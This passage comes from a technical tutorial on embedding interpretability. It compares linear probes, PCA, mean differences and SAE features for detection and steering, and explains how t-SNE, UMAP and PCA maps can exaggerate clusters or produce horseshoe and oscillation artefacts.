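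These findings don't carry over to the coordinates of an embedding. The neurons are hidden units inside a layer, and each is special because a function is applied to it separately. Most embedding coordinates aren't special in this way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain that a neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the main embedding that passes from layer to layer. Suppose one neuron has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 2, and another has (0.8, −0.6) and an activation of 1. Together they add (1.2, 1.6) + (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1). Both neurons contribute to each coordinate, even if each neuron has exactly one meaning.

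Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects something like superposition in the main embedding but not in the neurons. In theory, the coordinates of this embedding should have no special significance, as with word embeddings, though Anthropic acknowledged evidence to the contrary in 2023. Coordinates should also have no special significance in text and image embeddings trained only through cosines or dot products, because rotating all the embeddings together leaves those values unchanged.

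Each neuron also supplies a direction, the fixed vector along which it writes to the embedding space, and finding it requires neither labels nor an SAE. Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but the neurons' activations usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

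## Comparing labelled directions with unsupervised axes

In the toy colour space, a linear probe predicts lightness without error, although PCA ranks the lightness direction last, with only 2.4% of the variance. These results are compatible because a probe is fitted to predict the label, whereas PCA ranks directions only by variance. For texture, the probe and the first principal component are the same direction.

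### A fair protocol

Suppose someone wants to know whether PCA can replace the lightness probe. The table compares three candidate directions. R² is the share of a label's variance that the predictions explain. The last column gives the change in lightness, in standard deviations, after a one-standard-deviation step along each direction.

| Method | Direction | Needs lightness labels | R² | Change in lightness |
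|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | (0, 0, 0, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| First component | (1, 0, 0, 0) | No | 0 | 0 |
| Component most correlated with lightness | (0, 0, 0, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Reporting the last row as an unsupervised result would be misleading, because someone used lightness labels to pick the component. The best of many components can also correlate with the labels by chance, so it needs checking on new examples, as a probe does.

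Every method should get the same embeddings, pooled in the same way, and the same split into training, validation and test groups. To judge a new method, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, pick the method with the best validation score on each task and record its test score. They do this once with the new method among the candidates and once without it. The difference between the two test scores measures how much the new method helps someone who can't see the test labels. Picking by test score would favour methods with more variants to try.

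Prediction, stability and the effect of moving along the direction need separate scores, since a method can do well on one and badly on another. Prediction is measured by accuracy or R² on held-out groups. Stability is measured by the cosine between directions fitted to different samples, compared with the cosine expected by chance. The effect of moving is measured by how much the target property changes and how much everything else changes.

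The result of the last comparison can depend on the length of the step. In the toy space, a step of length 1 changes lightness by two standard deviations but texture by a third of one. If each step is one standard deviation of the scores along its direction, both properties change by exactly one standard deviation, but the texture step is six times as long. A careful comparison includes both versions.

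### Rainfall and elevation in satellite embeddings

AlphaEarth, a Google model, turns satellite observations of a place into an embedding of 64 numbers for each year. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (Rahman, Barrett and Last, 2026) examines 12.1 million of these embeddings, from points about 2.75 km apart across the contiguous United States between 2017 and 2023. It matches each embedding with 26 environmental variables, such as rainfall, temperature and elevation.

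At the national scale, PCA and probes both gave directions that people can name. The first principal component (17.6% of the variance) mostly followed moisture and vegetation, and the second (11.5%) followed temperature. Ridge probes trained on the whole country predicted individual properties with R² from 0.84 for precipitation to 0.98 for elevation.

The directions were much less consistent from place to place. Rahman and colleagues fitted new probes at 500 locations, using each location's 100 nearest neighbours, which span roughly 25 to 50 km, and compared these local directions with the national ones.

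| Property | Cosine between local and national probes | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | 0.14 | 82° |
| Temperature | 0.21 | 78° |
| Vegetation greenness | 0.28 | 74° |
| Elevation | 0.36 | 69° |

Random directions in 64 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.10, so the local precipitation directions had little in common with the national one. The first local and national PCA components also had little in common, with an average absolute cosine of 0.17 across 10,000 locations. The paper compares this with a chance value of 0.125, but the formula printed beside it, √(2/(π × 64)), evaluates to 0.0997. The 0.125 is 1/√64, the standard deviation of the cosine. The observed alignment is therefore 1.7 times the chance value, not 1.35 times, but still weak.

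They shifted each of the 500 embeddings along a direction, found the real embedding nearest to the new point, and compared the properties of the two places. A shift of one standard deviation along probe directions raised the target property by only 0.007 standard deviations on average, and local PCA directions raised it by 0.073. Both methods did badly compared with the toy space, where the same shift along the lightness direction would raise lightness by a full standard deviation. The local PCA directions also changed other properties substantially. More ambitious arithmetic, such as giving a forested mountain the rainfall of a wet lowland, failed as well.

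For each location and property, Rahman and colleagues took the ten largest local PCA components and chose the one most correlated with the property. This choice used the labels, so they were comparing two supervised methods, and the PCA method could use only directions with high variance.

That restriction may explain part of PCA's advantage. Each step was one standard deviation of the neighbours' scores along the direction, so steps were shorter along directions with less variance. The ten largest components have high variance by construction, but a probe can put much of its weight on low-variance directions, especially when they help cancel noise. After a short step, the nearest real embedding may be the starting point or a nearly identical place. Repeating the comparison with steps of equal length would show how much this matters.

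The paper gives two explanations for the rotating directions. The first is that the embeddings lie on a curved surface, so a direction that fits 100 neighbours stops working one step beyond them. The second is that environmental processes vary from place to place, so a local probe learns how properties vary together in its own neighbourhood, and that pattern need not hold elsewhere. Under this explanation, the space doesn't have to be unusually curved, and local probes are unsuitable for moving embeddings around.

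The earlier noise-cancelling example shows how the second explanation could work even in a flat space. Where the shared noise n varies, the best probe for the property c is proportional to (1.01, −1). In a region where n is constant, the best probe is (1, 0). The two probes are about 45 degrees apart, even though raising c adds (1, 0) to the embedding in both regions. Comparing writing directions between regions, as well as probe weights, would help tell the explanations apart.

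Some of the rotation may also be sampling error. An unpenalized regression with 64 weights fits random labels on 100 examples with an average R² of about 0.65. The local precipitation probes had a median R² of 0.93, and Rahman and colleagues point out that rainfall varies little within such a small area, which makes prediction easier. Refitting the probes on embeddings of the same places from another year would show how much of the rotation persists.

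The number of dimensions gives better evidence of curvature. The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², measures how many dimensions the variance is spread over, where the λ's are the variances along the principal components. It equals 1 if one component has all the variance and d if d components share it equally. A flat surface with d dimensions can't have a participation ratio above d. The satellite embeddings have a ratio of 13.3, but distances between close neighbours suggest that the surface has only about 10.4 dimensions. Unless that estimate is too low, the surface must bend through extra dimensions.

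Under both explanations, it is better to look up real places than to construct new embeddings by arithmetic. Places with similar embeddings usually had similar environments, most reliably in the Great Plains and least reliably in the Pacific Northwest. Rahman and colleagues also built a question-answering system on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its answers scored 3.79 out of 5 when it had access to the embeddings and geometric information, compared with 3.03 for the language model alone. Removing the tools that described the local geometry raised the score slightly, to 3.91.

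### Detection and steering in language models

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured detection and steering separately for the same concepts. They used two layers in each of two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, with 500 concepts per layer taken from written descriptions of SAE directions. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. The test texts included difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense.

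To test steering, the researchers changed the model's embeddings while it answered ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and any rating of 0 made the overall score 0. They chose the steering strength for each method and concept on half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

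| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE direction chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE direction chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe and the mean difference were equally good at detection, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well. We would expect this if the probe's weights are good reading directions but poor writing directions. ReFT-r1, a method introduced with the benchmark, trains one vector for both detection and steering, and it performed closest to prompting.

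Choosing the SAE direction with labels instead of written descriptions raised its detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the SAE's poor detection came from relying on the descriptions. The change did not improve steering. The high detection scores are less impressive given that a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

PCA was at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues computed the component only from texts that expressed the concept, so it described how those texts differed from one another. However, including texts that didn't express the concept made no significant difference, which suggests that the concept was seldom the largest source of variation.

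A newer study offers more favourable evidence for steering with SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE directions with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each direction, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it and tested how well this share predicted each tag. After removing rare tags and directions with little influence on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches.

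For several of the sites, these directions steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, scored about 0.6 on this model, while the original SAE directions scored less than 0.2. Prompting still worked better. Filtering for influence on the output helped only modestly, so most of the gain came from using real data to choose and label the directions.

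AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether the SAE has a direction for it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept whichever pairs of tag and direction matched best. They therefore showed that some SAE directions steer well, but not that an SAE has a good direction for any given concept. Prompting also scored higher with their simpler labels than with the old descriptions. They took the score for the mean difference from AxBench and did not test that method on the same tags, so how it ranks against the improved SAE directions is unknown.

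### Mean difference and PCA of paired differences

Researchers also apply PCA to the differences between matched examples. Suppose each pair in the toy space has a light swatch and a dark one of the same hue, and their fourth coordinates always differ by 1. Their textures differ by a random amount δ, which averages 0. The differences are then (3δ, 0, 0, 1), and their average over many pairs approaches (0, 0, 0, 1), the lightness direction.

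PCA first subtracts the average difference, which removes lightness and leaves only texture. Subtracting half of the pairs in the opposite order preserves lightness, because it then contributes +1 or −1 and has a variance of 1. Texture has 9 times the variance of δ, so the first component is lightness only if the standard deviation of δ is below 1/3. Above that, PCA returns texture, while the mean difference still returns lightness.

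The mean difference has the opposite weakness. When the light swatches were also rough, it mixed lightness with texture. PCA could in principle separate the two, but only if lightness varied more than anything else.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) compared these two methods in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They fitted directions to pairs of correct and incorrect programs, then used the directions to pick the correct program out of four candidates without running any code. They tested four language models on HumanEval, which has 164 self-contained problems, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks that use external libraries. They repeated the comparison with different prompts and pooling methods.

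When the training pairs came from the same benchmark as the test, the mean difference picked the correct program 56.7% of the time on BigCodeBench and 52.8% on HumanEval, averaged over all settings. The averages for both methods together were 52% and 50%, so PCA averaged about 47% on each, compared with 25% for guessing. Using the mean difference was the only choice that improved results on both benchmarks. The version of PCA tested centres the differences, so it may lose part of the signal if they all run from incorrect to correct.

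The choice of pooling could matter more than the choice of method. On BigCodeBench, with a neutral prompt, the mean difference reached 71 to 77% when the embedding was an average over the program's tokens, but only 48 to 54% with the last token alone. On HumanEval the last token did better, with 65 to 75% against 50 to 64% for the average. Fixing the pooling in advance could have put either method at an unfair disadvantage.

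The directions also depended on where the training programs came from. Average accuracy on BigCodeBench fell from 52% to 35% when the pairs came from another benchmark, MBPP+, and to 22% when a language model had generated the tasks. On HumanEval, it fell from 50% to 43% with the MBPP+ pairs and to 42% with the generated tasks.

Ribeiro and colleagues expected cleaner pairs to help, so they made incorrect programs by introducing a single fault into correct ones. On BigCodeBench, the mean difference from these pairs scored 83.3% on unseen pairs of the same kind but 19.6% on the benchmark's own candidates. On HumanEval, the scores were 71.6% and 47.6%. Matched pairs remove irrelevant differences, but telling a program from a faulty copy may be a different task from judging independently written programs.

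Part of the BigCodeBench failure came from choosing the wrong layer. The original choice was the layer that best separated the artificial pairs, and it gave 19.6% accuracy. Choosing the layer with validation examples from the benchmark raised accuracy to 32.9%. Choosing it with the test labels raised accuracy to 36.8%, still far below the 61.6% for ordinary pairs when their layer was chosen the same way. Reporting only the best layer's accuracy would have hidden much of the problem.

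### Probes in a PCA subspace

Hybrid methods use unlabelled structure to limit what a probe can learn. The simplest one fits the probe only to the scores on the first k principal components. With few labelled examples, this reduces overfitting because the probe has only k weights. In the toy space, though, dropping the fourth component would remove lightness, so k should be chosen using the validation set.

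Ridge regression is a milder version of the same idea. It multiplies the unpenalised weight on each component by λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ), where λᵢ is the component's variance and λ is the penalty. With λ = 1, a probe in the toy space keeps 9/10 of its weight on texture and 0.25/1.25, or one fifth, of its weight on lightness. Kantamneni and colleagues used both kinds of probe as baselines for language models. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty on the full embeddings was most often the best method, ahead of regression on up to 100 components.

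Another hybrid applies PCA to the probe directions instead of the embeddings. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, trained probes for all 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes. If each combination's vector is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, the 36 vectors vary along only 5 + 5 = 10 dimensions. They therefore kept the first ten principal components of the probe directions and projected each probe onto them. This removes the parts of each probe that don't fit the pattern shared by the whole set.

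They tested the vectors by steering. If an embedding h has a score s = h · a on the unit vector a for the old concept, the method subtracts sa and adds sb, where b is the unit vector for the new concept. The change is therefore larger when the original concept is stronger. In one test, they tried to make three image-and-text models report a different colour for the object in a photograph, with 300 attempts per model. They included centroids in the comparison. A colour's centroid is its average embedding minus the overall average.

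| Vector | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probe after PCA | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

In a harder steering test, the model had to report a new combination of colour and shape and stop reporting the old one. The plain probes succeeded in at most 2% of attempts. PCA raised their success rate to 44.2%, 46.8% and 17.9% in the three models, compared with 78.1%, 35.9% and 75.3% for the centroids. The centroids were therefore still better in two of the three models.

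For the colour test, Savietto and colleagues trained the probes on pictures of several objects but computed the centroids from pictures of one object, so some of the difference between probes and centroids could come from the pictures rather than the method. The gain from PCA is easier to interpret because PCA starts from the same probes.

### Sparse probes on SAE features

A probe can also use SAE activations as its inputs. The user computes the activations for each labelled example, selects a few features that differ most between the classes, and fits a logistic regression to them. This gives a short, readable list of features and weights. Since the SAE sets most activations to zero, the complete classifier is not linear in the original embedding and has no single direction there. To steer with it, the user can add up those features' dictionary directions, weighted by the probe. But the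 weights were fitted to classify examples, so they may include features that only cancel noise.

Selecting features uses labels, so it must use only the training set. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects 1, 20 or 100 features by how much information each feature's activity gives about the label, and repeats the selection within every training fold. It also compares the results with probes on 20 randomly chosen active features, which shows whether the selection helps.

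Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether a sentence was grammatical. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features, and the baselines included logistic regression, small neural networks and nearest-neighbour methods on the original embeddings. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score.

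SAE probes produced no meaningful average improvement with unequal classes, incorrect labels or small training sets, where a few meaningful features might have been easier to learn from than thousands of coordinates. They also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it didn't respond to the phrase.

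An earlier Anthropic report found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that an unequal comparison could produce such an advantage. When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets. When the SAE probes could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, but the baselines still used only the last token, the share rose to 19.6%. Giving the baselines a learned way to combine all the tokens reduced the share to 8.7%.

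A readable list of features can still help people find problems in a dataset. In a probing task to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, one of the best features responded mainly to full stops. The AI-written texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. Ordinary logistic regression could reveal the same shortcut, but only after someone ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and checked where it responded most strongly.

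## What two-dimensional maps preserve and distort

A direction, whether found from labels or by PCA, gives each embedding one score. A map shows all the embeddings at once, so people can notice groups, gaps and curves that they had no label for. t-SNE and UMAP, the two most popular methods for drawing such maps, keep points close to their nearest neighbours but distort most larger distances. PCA maps preserve large distances better, but they can turn a simple ordering into an arch.

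### How t-SNE works

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It starts by turning the distances around each point into probabilities. The probability that point i picks point j as a neighbour is

P(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where d is the distance in the full space, the sum covers every point except i, and σᵢ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

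Suppose four points form two pairs, with a distance of 1 within each pair and 2 between points from different pairs. With σ = 1, the weight from each point to its partner is exp(−0.5) = 0.607, and the weight to each of the other two points is exp(−2) = 0.135. Dividing by the total of 0.877 gives probabilities of 0.69, 0.15 and 0.15.

Users don't set σ themselves. They choose a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. It equals 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. Thirty equally likely neighbours give a perplexity of 30, and the three probabilities above give 2.3. t-SNE adjusts σᵢ separately for each point until it reaches the chosen perplexity, so σ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. It then combines the two probabilities for each pair:

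Pᵢⱼ = (P(j|i) + P(i|j)) / 2n

where n is the number of points.

The similarity of two points in the map depends on the distance r between them there:

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + rᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + rₖₗ²)⁻¹

Similarities in the map are normalized by a sum over all pairs. The curve used to compute them has a heavier tail than the Gaussian used in the full space, meaning it falls more slowly at large distances. A plane has too little room to keep every moderately distant point at its proper distance, and the heavy tail lets these points spread out. Before normalization, a Gaussian with σ = 1 gives 0.607 at a distance of 1 and 0.011 at a distance of 3. The map's curve reaches these values at distances of 0.81 and 9.4, so close points move slightly closer together and moderately distant ones move much further apart.

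Finally, t-SNE moves the points in the map to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities:

Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

A pair with P = 0.1 and Q = 0.01 adds 0.23 to this sum, whereas a pair with P = 0.01 and Q = 0.1 subtracts 0.02. The second error still increases other terms in the sum, because the Q values must add up to 1 and an excess for one pair leaves less for the others. But separating true neighbours increases the sum far more than placing unrelated points together. The minimisation starts from an initial layout and improves it in small steps, so different starting layouts can lead to different maps.

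### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derived their method from topology, but its steps resemble those of t-SNE. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021), in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*, compare the two in detail. UMAP links each point only to its k nearest neighbours, 15 by default, with weights

v(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, so that neighbour always gets a weight of 1. UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the k weights add to log₂ k. It combines the two weights for a pair by adding them and subtracting their product, so weights of 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.7.

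In the map, the similarity of two points is w = 1 / (1 + a r²ᵇ). With a = b = 1, this is the t-SNE curve before division by the sum over all pairs, a step that UMAP omits. UMAP then minimises the cross-entropy

Σ [v log(v/w) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. UMAP saves time by applying the second term to only a few randomly chosen points at each step.

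De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, conclude that the main practical difference between UMAP and t-SNE is UMAP's stronger attraction, which produces tighter clusters. They consider the different formulas for the weights unimportant. When they mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, UMAP separated the broad topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasised smaller ones such as individual countries.

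### Axes, sizes and gaps

The horizontal and vertical axes of t-SNE and UMAP maps have no meaning by themselves, as in multidimensional scaling. PCA axes are directions in the embedding space, but t-SNE and UMAP place each point freely, as Lai, Heiter and colleagues (2025) explain in *InfoClus*. Moving right in one part of the map can therefore correspond to a different change from moving right in another.

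Bell, Golden and colleagues (2025), in *From black box to glass box*, trained a network to compute UMAP positions in a way that shows exactly how much each input feature contributes to each position. This is useful when the features have names, such as genes, but less useful for text embeddings, whose coordinates usually have no names.

The size of a cluster in the map is a poor guide to how varied its members are, because σ adapts to the local density. Neighbours at distances 1 and 2 with σ = 1 get the same probabilities as neighbours at distances 10 and 20 with σ = 10. A cluster ten times as wide as another in the original space can therefore take up the same area in the map.

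Gaps between clusters are equally hard to interpret. With σ = 1, the Gaussian weight of a point 6 units away is about 0.00000002, which is effectively zero, as is the even smaller weight of a point 60 units away. If two clusters each contain enough points to supply all of their members' neighbours, moving the clusters from 6 to 60 units apart barely changes the map.

A map may also show a gap where the data are continuous. De Bodt and colleagues mapped the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations and warn that someone with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (Nylund, Correll and Padilla, 2026) describes the criticism of a US genome project that published a UMAP map coloured by self-reported race. The map's sharp clusters appeared to show that race is biologically determined,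 but UMAP had produced the sharpness.

### Different data, same map

A t-SNE map can show two clearly separate groups even when the groups are barely separated in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma proved this in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) using the silhouette score, which measures how separate clusters are. A point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 indicates strong separation, and 0 indicates none. In the example of two pairs, every point scores (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

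Now add 99 to every squared distance.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances within and between pairs | 1 and 4 | 100 and 103 |
| Distances within and between pairs | 1 and 2 | 10 and 10.15 |
| Silhouette | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Neighbour probabilities | 0.69, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.69, 0.15, 0.15 |

The probabilities stay the same because

exp(−(d² + 99) / 2σ²) = exp(−99 / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

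The factor exp(−99 / 2σ²) appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. This is true for any σ, so the same perplexity gives the same σ. These probabilities are all that t-SNE uses from the data, so the maps it can produce are identical.

Real points can have these distances. Each point can be given its own extra coordinate, which is 7.04 for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ by 7.04 in two of the new coordinates, which adds 2 × 7.04² ≈ 99 to their squared distance.

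The theorem applies to any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points. For any fraction ε, Bergam and colleagues can construct another dataset with exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity but a silhouette ε times as large. A map with a perfect silhouette of 1 can therefore come from data with a silhouette of 0.01. They also constructed such a counterpart for a real dataset of gene activity in 2,638 cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

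A second theorem covers the opposite problem, in which nearly identical data give very different maps. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, there are two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances differ by as little as we like. This is possible because adding a large constant to a dataset's squared distances and then scaling them down makes all the distances nearly equal without changing its t-SNE map. In a demonstration with 200 equally spaced points, changing the squared distances by 1% or less produced strikingly different maps.

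The first theorem shows that a t-SNE map contains no information about how strongly groups are separated. It doesn't show that t-SNE creates groups from nothing, because adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change the order of any point's neighbours. Ignoring the constant can be useful, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, independent noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE removes this amount automatically. But the map looks the same whether the constant is noise or a real difference between individuals.

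Many people reduce the embeddings with PCA before running t-SNE. The cancellation is then no longer exact, but Bergam and colleagues still found similar maps for data with very different silhouettes. UMAP has a related weakness because it subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour. Adding a constant to every distance, rather than to every squared distance, therefore leaves its weights unchanged. On the impostor cell data, UMAP produced similar clusters in different positions.

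### One added point, and outliers

A single extra point can hide clusters that t-SNE would otherwise show. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE displayed both. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, but the PCA map hardly changed.

High-dimensional distances explain the effect. Suppose every coordinate has a variance of 1 within each cluster and the cluster centres are 10 apart. Two points from the same cluster are typically √4000 = 63.2 apart, and two from different clusters are 64.0 apart. But the added point is only about √(2000 + 25) = 45 from each of them. It becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every point and takes a large share of their neighbour probabilities, which grows as the perplexity falls.

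When t-SNE's perplexity is 1, each original point gives all its neighbor weight to the added point. Bergam and colleagues proved that, in this case, adding one point can give two datasets the same maps even though one has a silhouette score of at least 0.42 and the other has no clusters. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but adding several could change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

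The effect also occurs in text embeddings. In a map of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 220 points designed to attract neighbours halved the topics' silhouette score. But adding 1,100 distant outliers did no damage, because t-SNE absorbed them into the existing map.

That tolerance makes t-SNE unsuitable for finding outliers. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by the gap between it and the other points, divided by the width of the rest of the data. They proved that in a t-SNE map of a large dataset this ratio can't exceed about 3.3, however extreme the outlier was originally. In practice the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2.

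t-SNE limits how far an outlier can sit from the other points because each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, however far away its neighbours are. Even an extreme outlier is therefore pulled towards the others with a fixed minimum of attraction. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

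### Why PCA draws circles and arches

PCA maps avoid some of these problems because they are projections, but they can mislead when the inputs form a sequence. Computing PCA from a table of dot products between the centred embeddings helps show why. The items' scores on a component form an eigenvector of this table, so multiplying the table by the list of scores returns the same list times a constant. The larger the constant, the more variance the component has.

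Suppose that n items form a closed ring and that the dot product of two items depends only on the number of steps m between them. Call it s(m). Multiplying the table by the list cos(ωj), where ω is a whole number of turns divided by n, gives for item i

Σₘ s(m) cos(ω(i − m)) = cos(ωi) × Σₘ s(m) cos(ωm)

The sine terms cancel because m steps forwards and m steps backwards have the same similarity. So the cosine is an eigenvector, and by the same argument the sine is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. If the wave that makes a single turn has the most variance, as it does when similarity falls smoothly with distance, the first two components are its cosine and sine, which form a circle when plotted against each other.

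As a small example, suppose each of the four seasons has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons on either side and 0 with the opposite one. Multiplying the table of these dot products by (1, 0, −1, 0) returns the same list, and so does multiplying it by (0, 1, 0, −1). The map therefore places winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), evenly spaced on a circle. Subtracting the average makes winter and summer look like opposites, although their original dot product of 0 meant they were unrelated.

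An open sequence, meaning one with two ends, appears as an arch on a two-dimensional map. Suppose each item differs from the previous one by a step of length 1 in a new direction, perpendicular to all earlier steps. Three such items could be at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first and last are 1.41 apart, but they would be 2 apart if all three lay in order on a straight line. In a longer sequence, items 100 steps apart are only 10 times as far from each other as neighbours are.

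For this sequence, the table of dot products reverses a simple operation that takes twice each item's value and subtracts the values of its two neighbours. The two therefore have the same eigenvectors. Applied to a cosine, the operation gives

2cos(ωi) − cos(ω(i − 1)) − cos(ω(i + 1)) = (2 − 2cos ω) cos(ωi)

which is the same cosine times a constant. The ends have only one neighbour each, which allows only the waves that are flat at both ends. If t runs from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, these are cos(πt), cos(2πt), cos(3πt) and so on. Call the first x and the second y. Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1,

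y = 2x² − 1

which is a parabola. The variances fall with the square of the frequency, so in a long sequence the first component has 61% of the variance and the second 15%.

The second axis of the arch only separates the middle of the sequence from its ends. It is a mathematical by-product, so a name for it would not describe a second property of the items. If every step went in the same direction, the items would lie on a straight line and PCA would need only one component.

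Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, found it in the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed, reduced the influence of large distances, and applied multidimensional scaling. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

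A model that places each party's members along a line from left to right reproduces the picture. For one party alone, the two components are approximately sin(3.67(t − 0.5)) and cos(6.39(t − 0.5)). The second frequency isn't exactly twice the first, so here the arch isn't exactly a parabola. Horseshoes are so common because, for a broad class of similarity tables, the first component rises steadily along the sequence and the second has a single peak or trough.

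The order along a horseshoe can still be informative. It mostly agreed with ratings of how liberal each member was. But two Republicans, both rated 15% liberal, ranked 248th and 373rd in the map. Each had taken the liberal side on 3 of the 20 votes used for the rating, with no votes in common.

### Oscillations that aren't in the data

Later components have more waves, and plotting one against another gives the looping shapes known as Lissajous curves. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved that a long random walk in many dimensions produces these curves too. A random walk has no turning points, so loops in a PCA map of a model's training history may mean nothing. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) interprets a turning point in such a map only because the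 model's errors on unfamiliar data showed the same trend.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of brain activity. Shinn (2023) called the waves "phantom oscillations", and Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain that smooth signals and small shifts in time can both produce them. Suppose that every neuron responds with the same single bump z(t), but some respond slightly earlier than others. For a small shift τ,

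z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t)

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows that PCA then returns the bump and something close to its slope, z′, as separate components. The slope goes up and then down like a wave, although no neuron oscillates.

Phantom oscillations follow a recognisable pattern, according to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024). Each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper examined a model trained on nuclear physics and found that the first two components of its proton-number embeddings separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness can't explain this, because it would give neighbouring numbers similar scores.

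Some waves in language models do reflect the data. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months or two years occur together in text depends mainly on the time between them. From this they predicted that months would form a closed loop and years an open, winding curve, and both predictions matched word embeddings and large language models. The circle of months therefore reflects a real cycle in the text. But simple word statistics are enough to produce it, so its presence doesn't show that a model uses it to reason about dates.

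The circle of months also remained when Karkada and colleagues removed all information about how often months occur together. Word embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in the right order, because how often each month occurs with other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", still contained information about the calendar. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain the spherical map of the night sky.

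### What maps are good for

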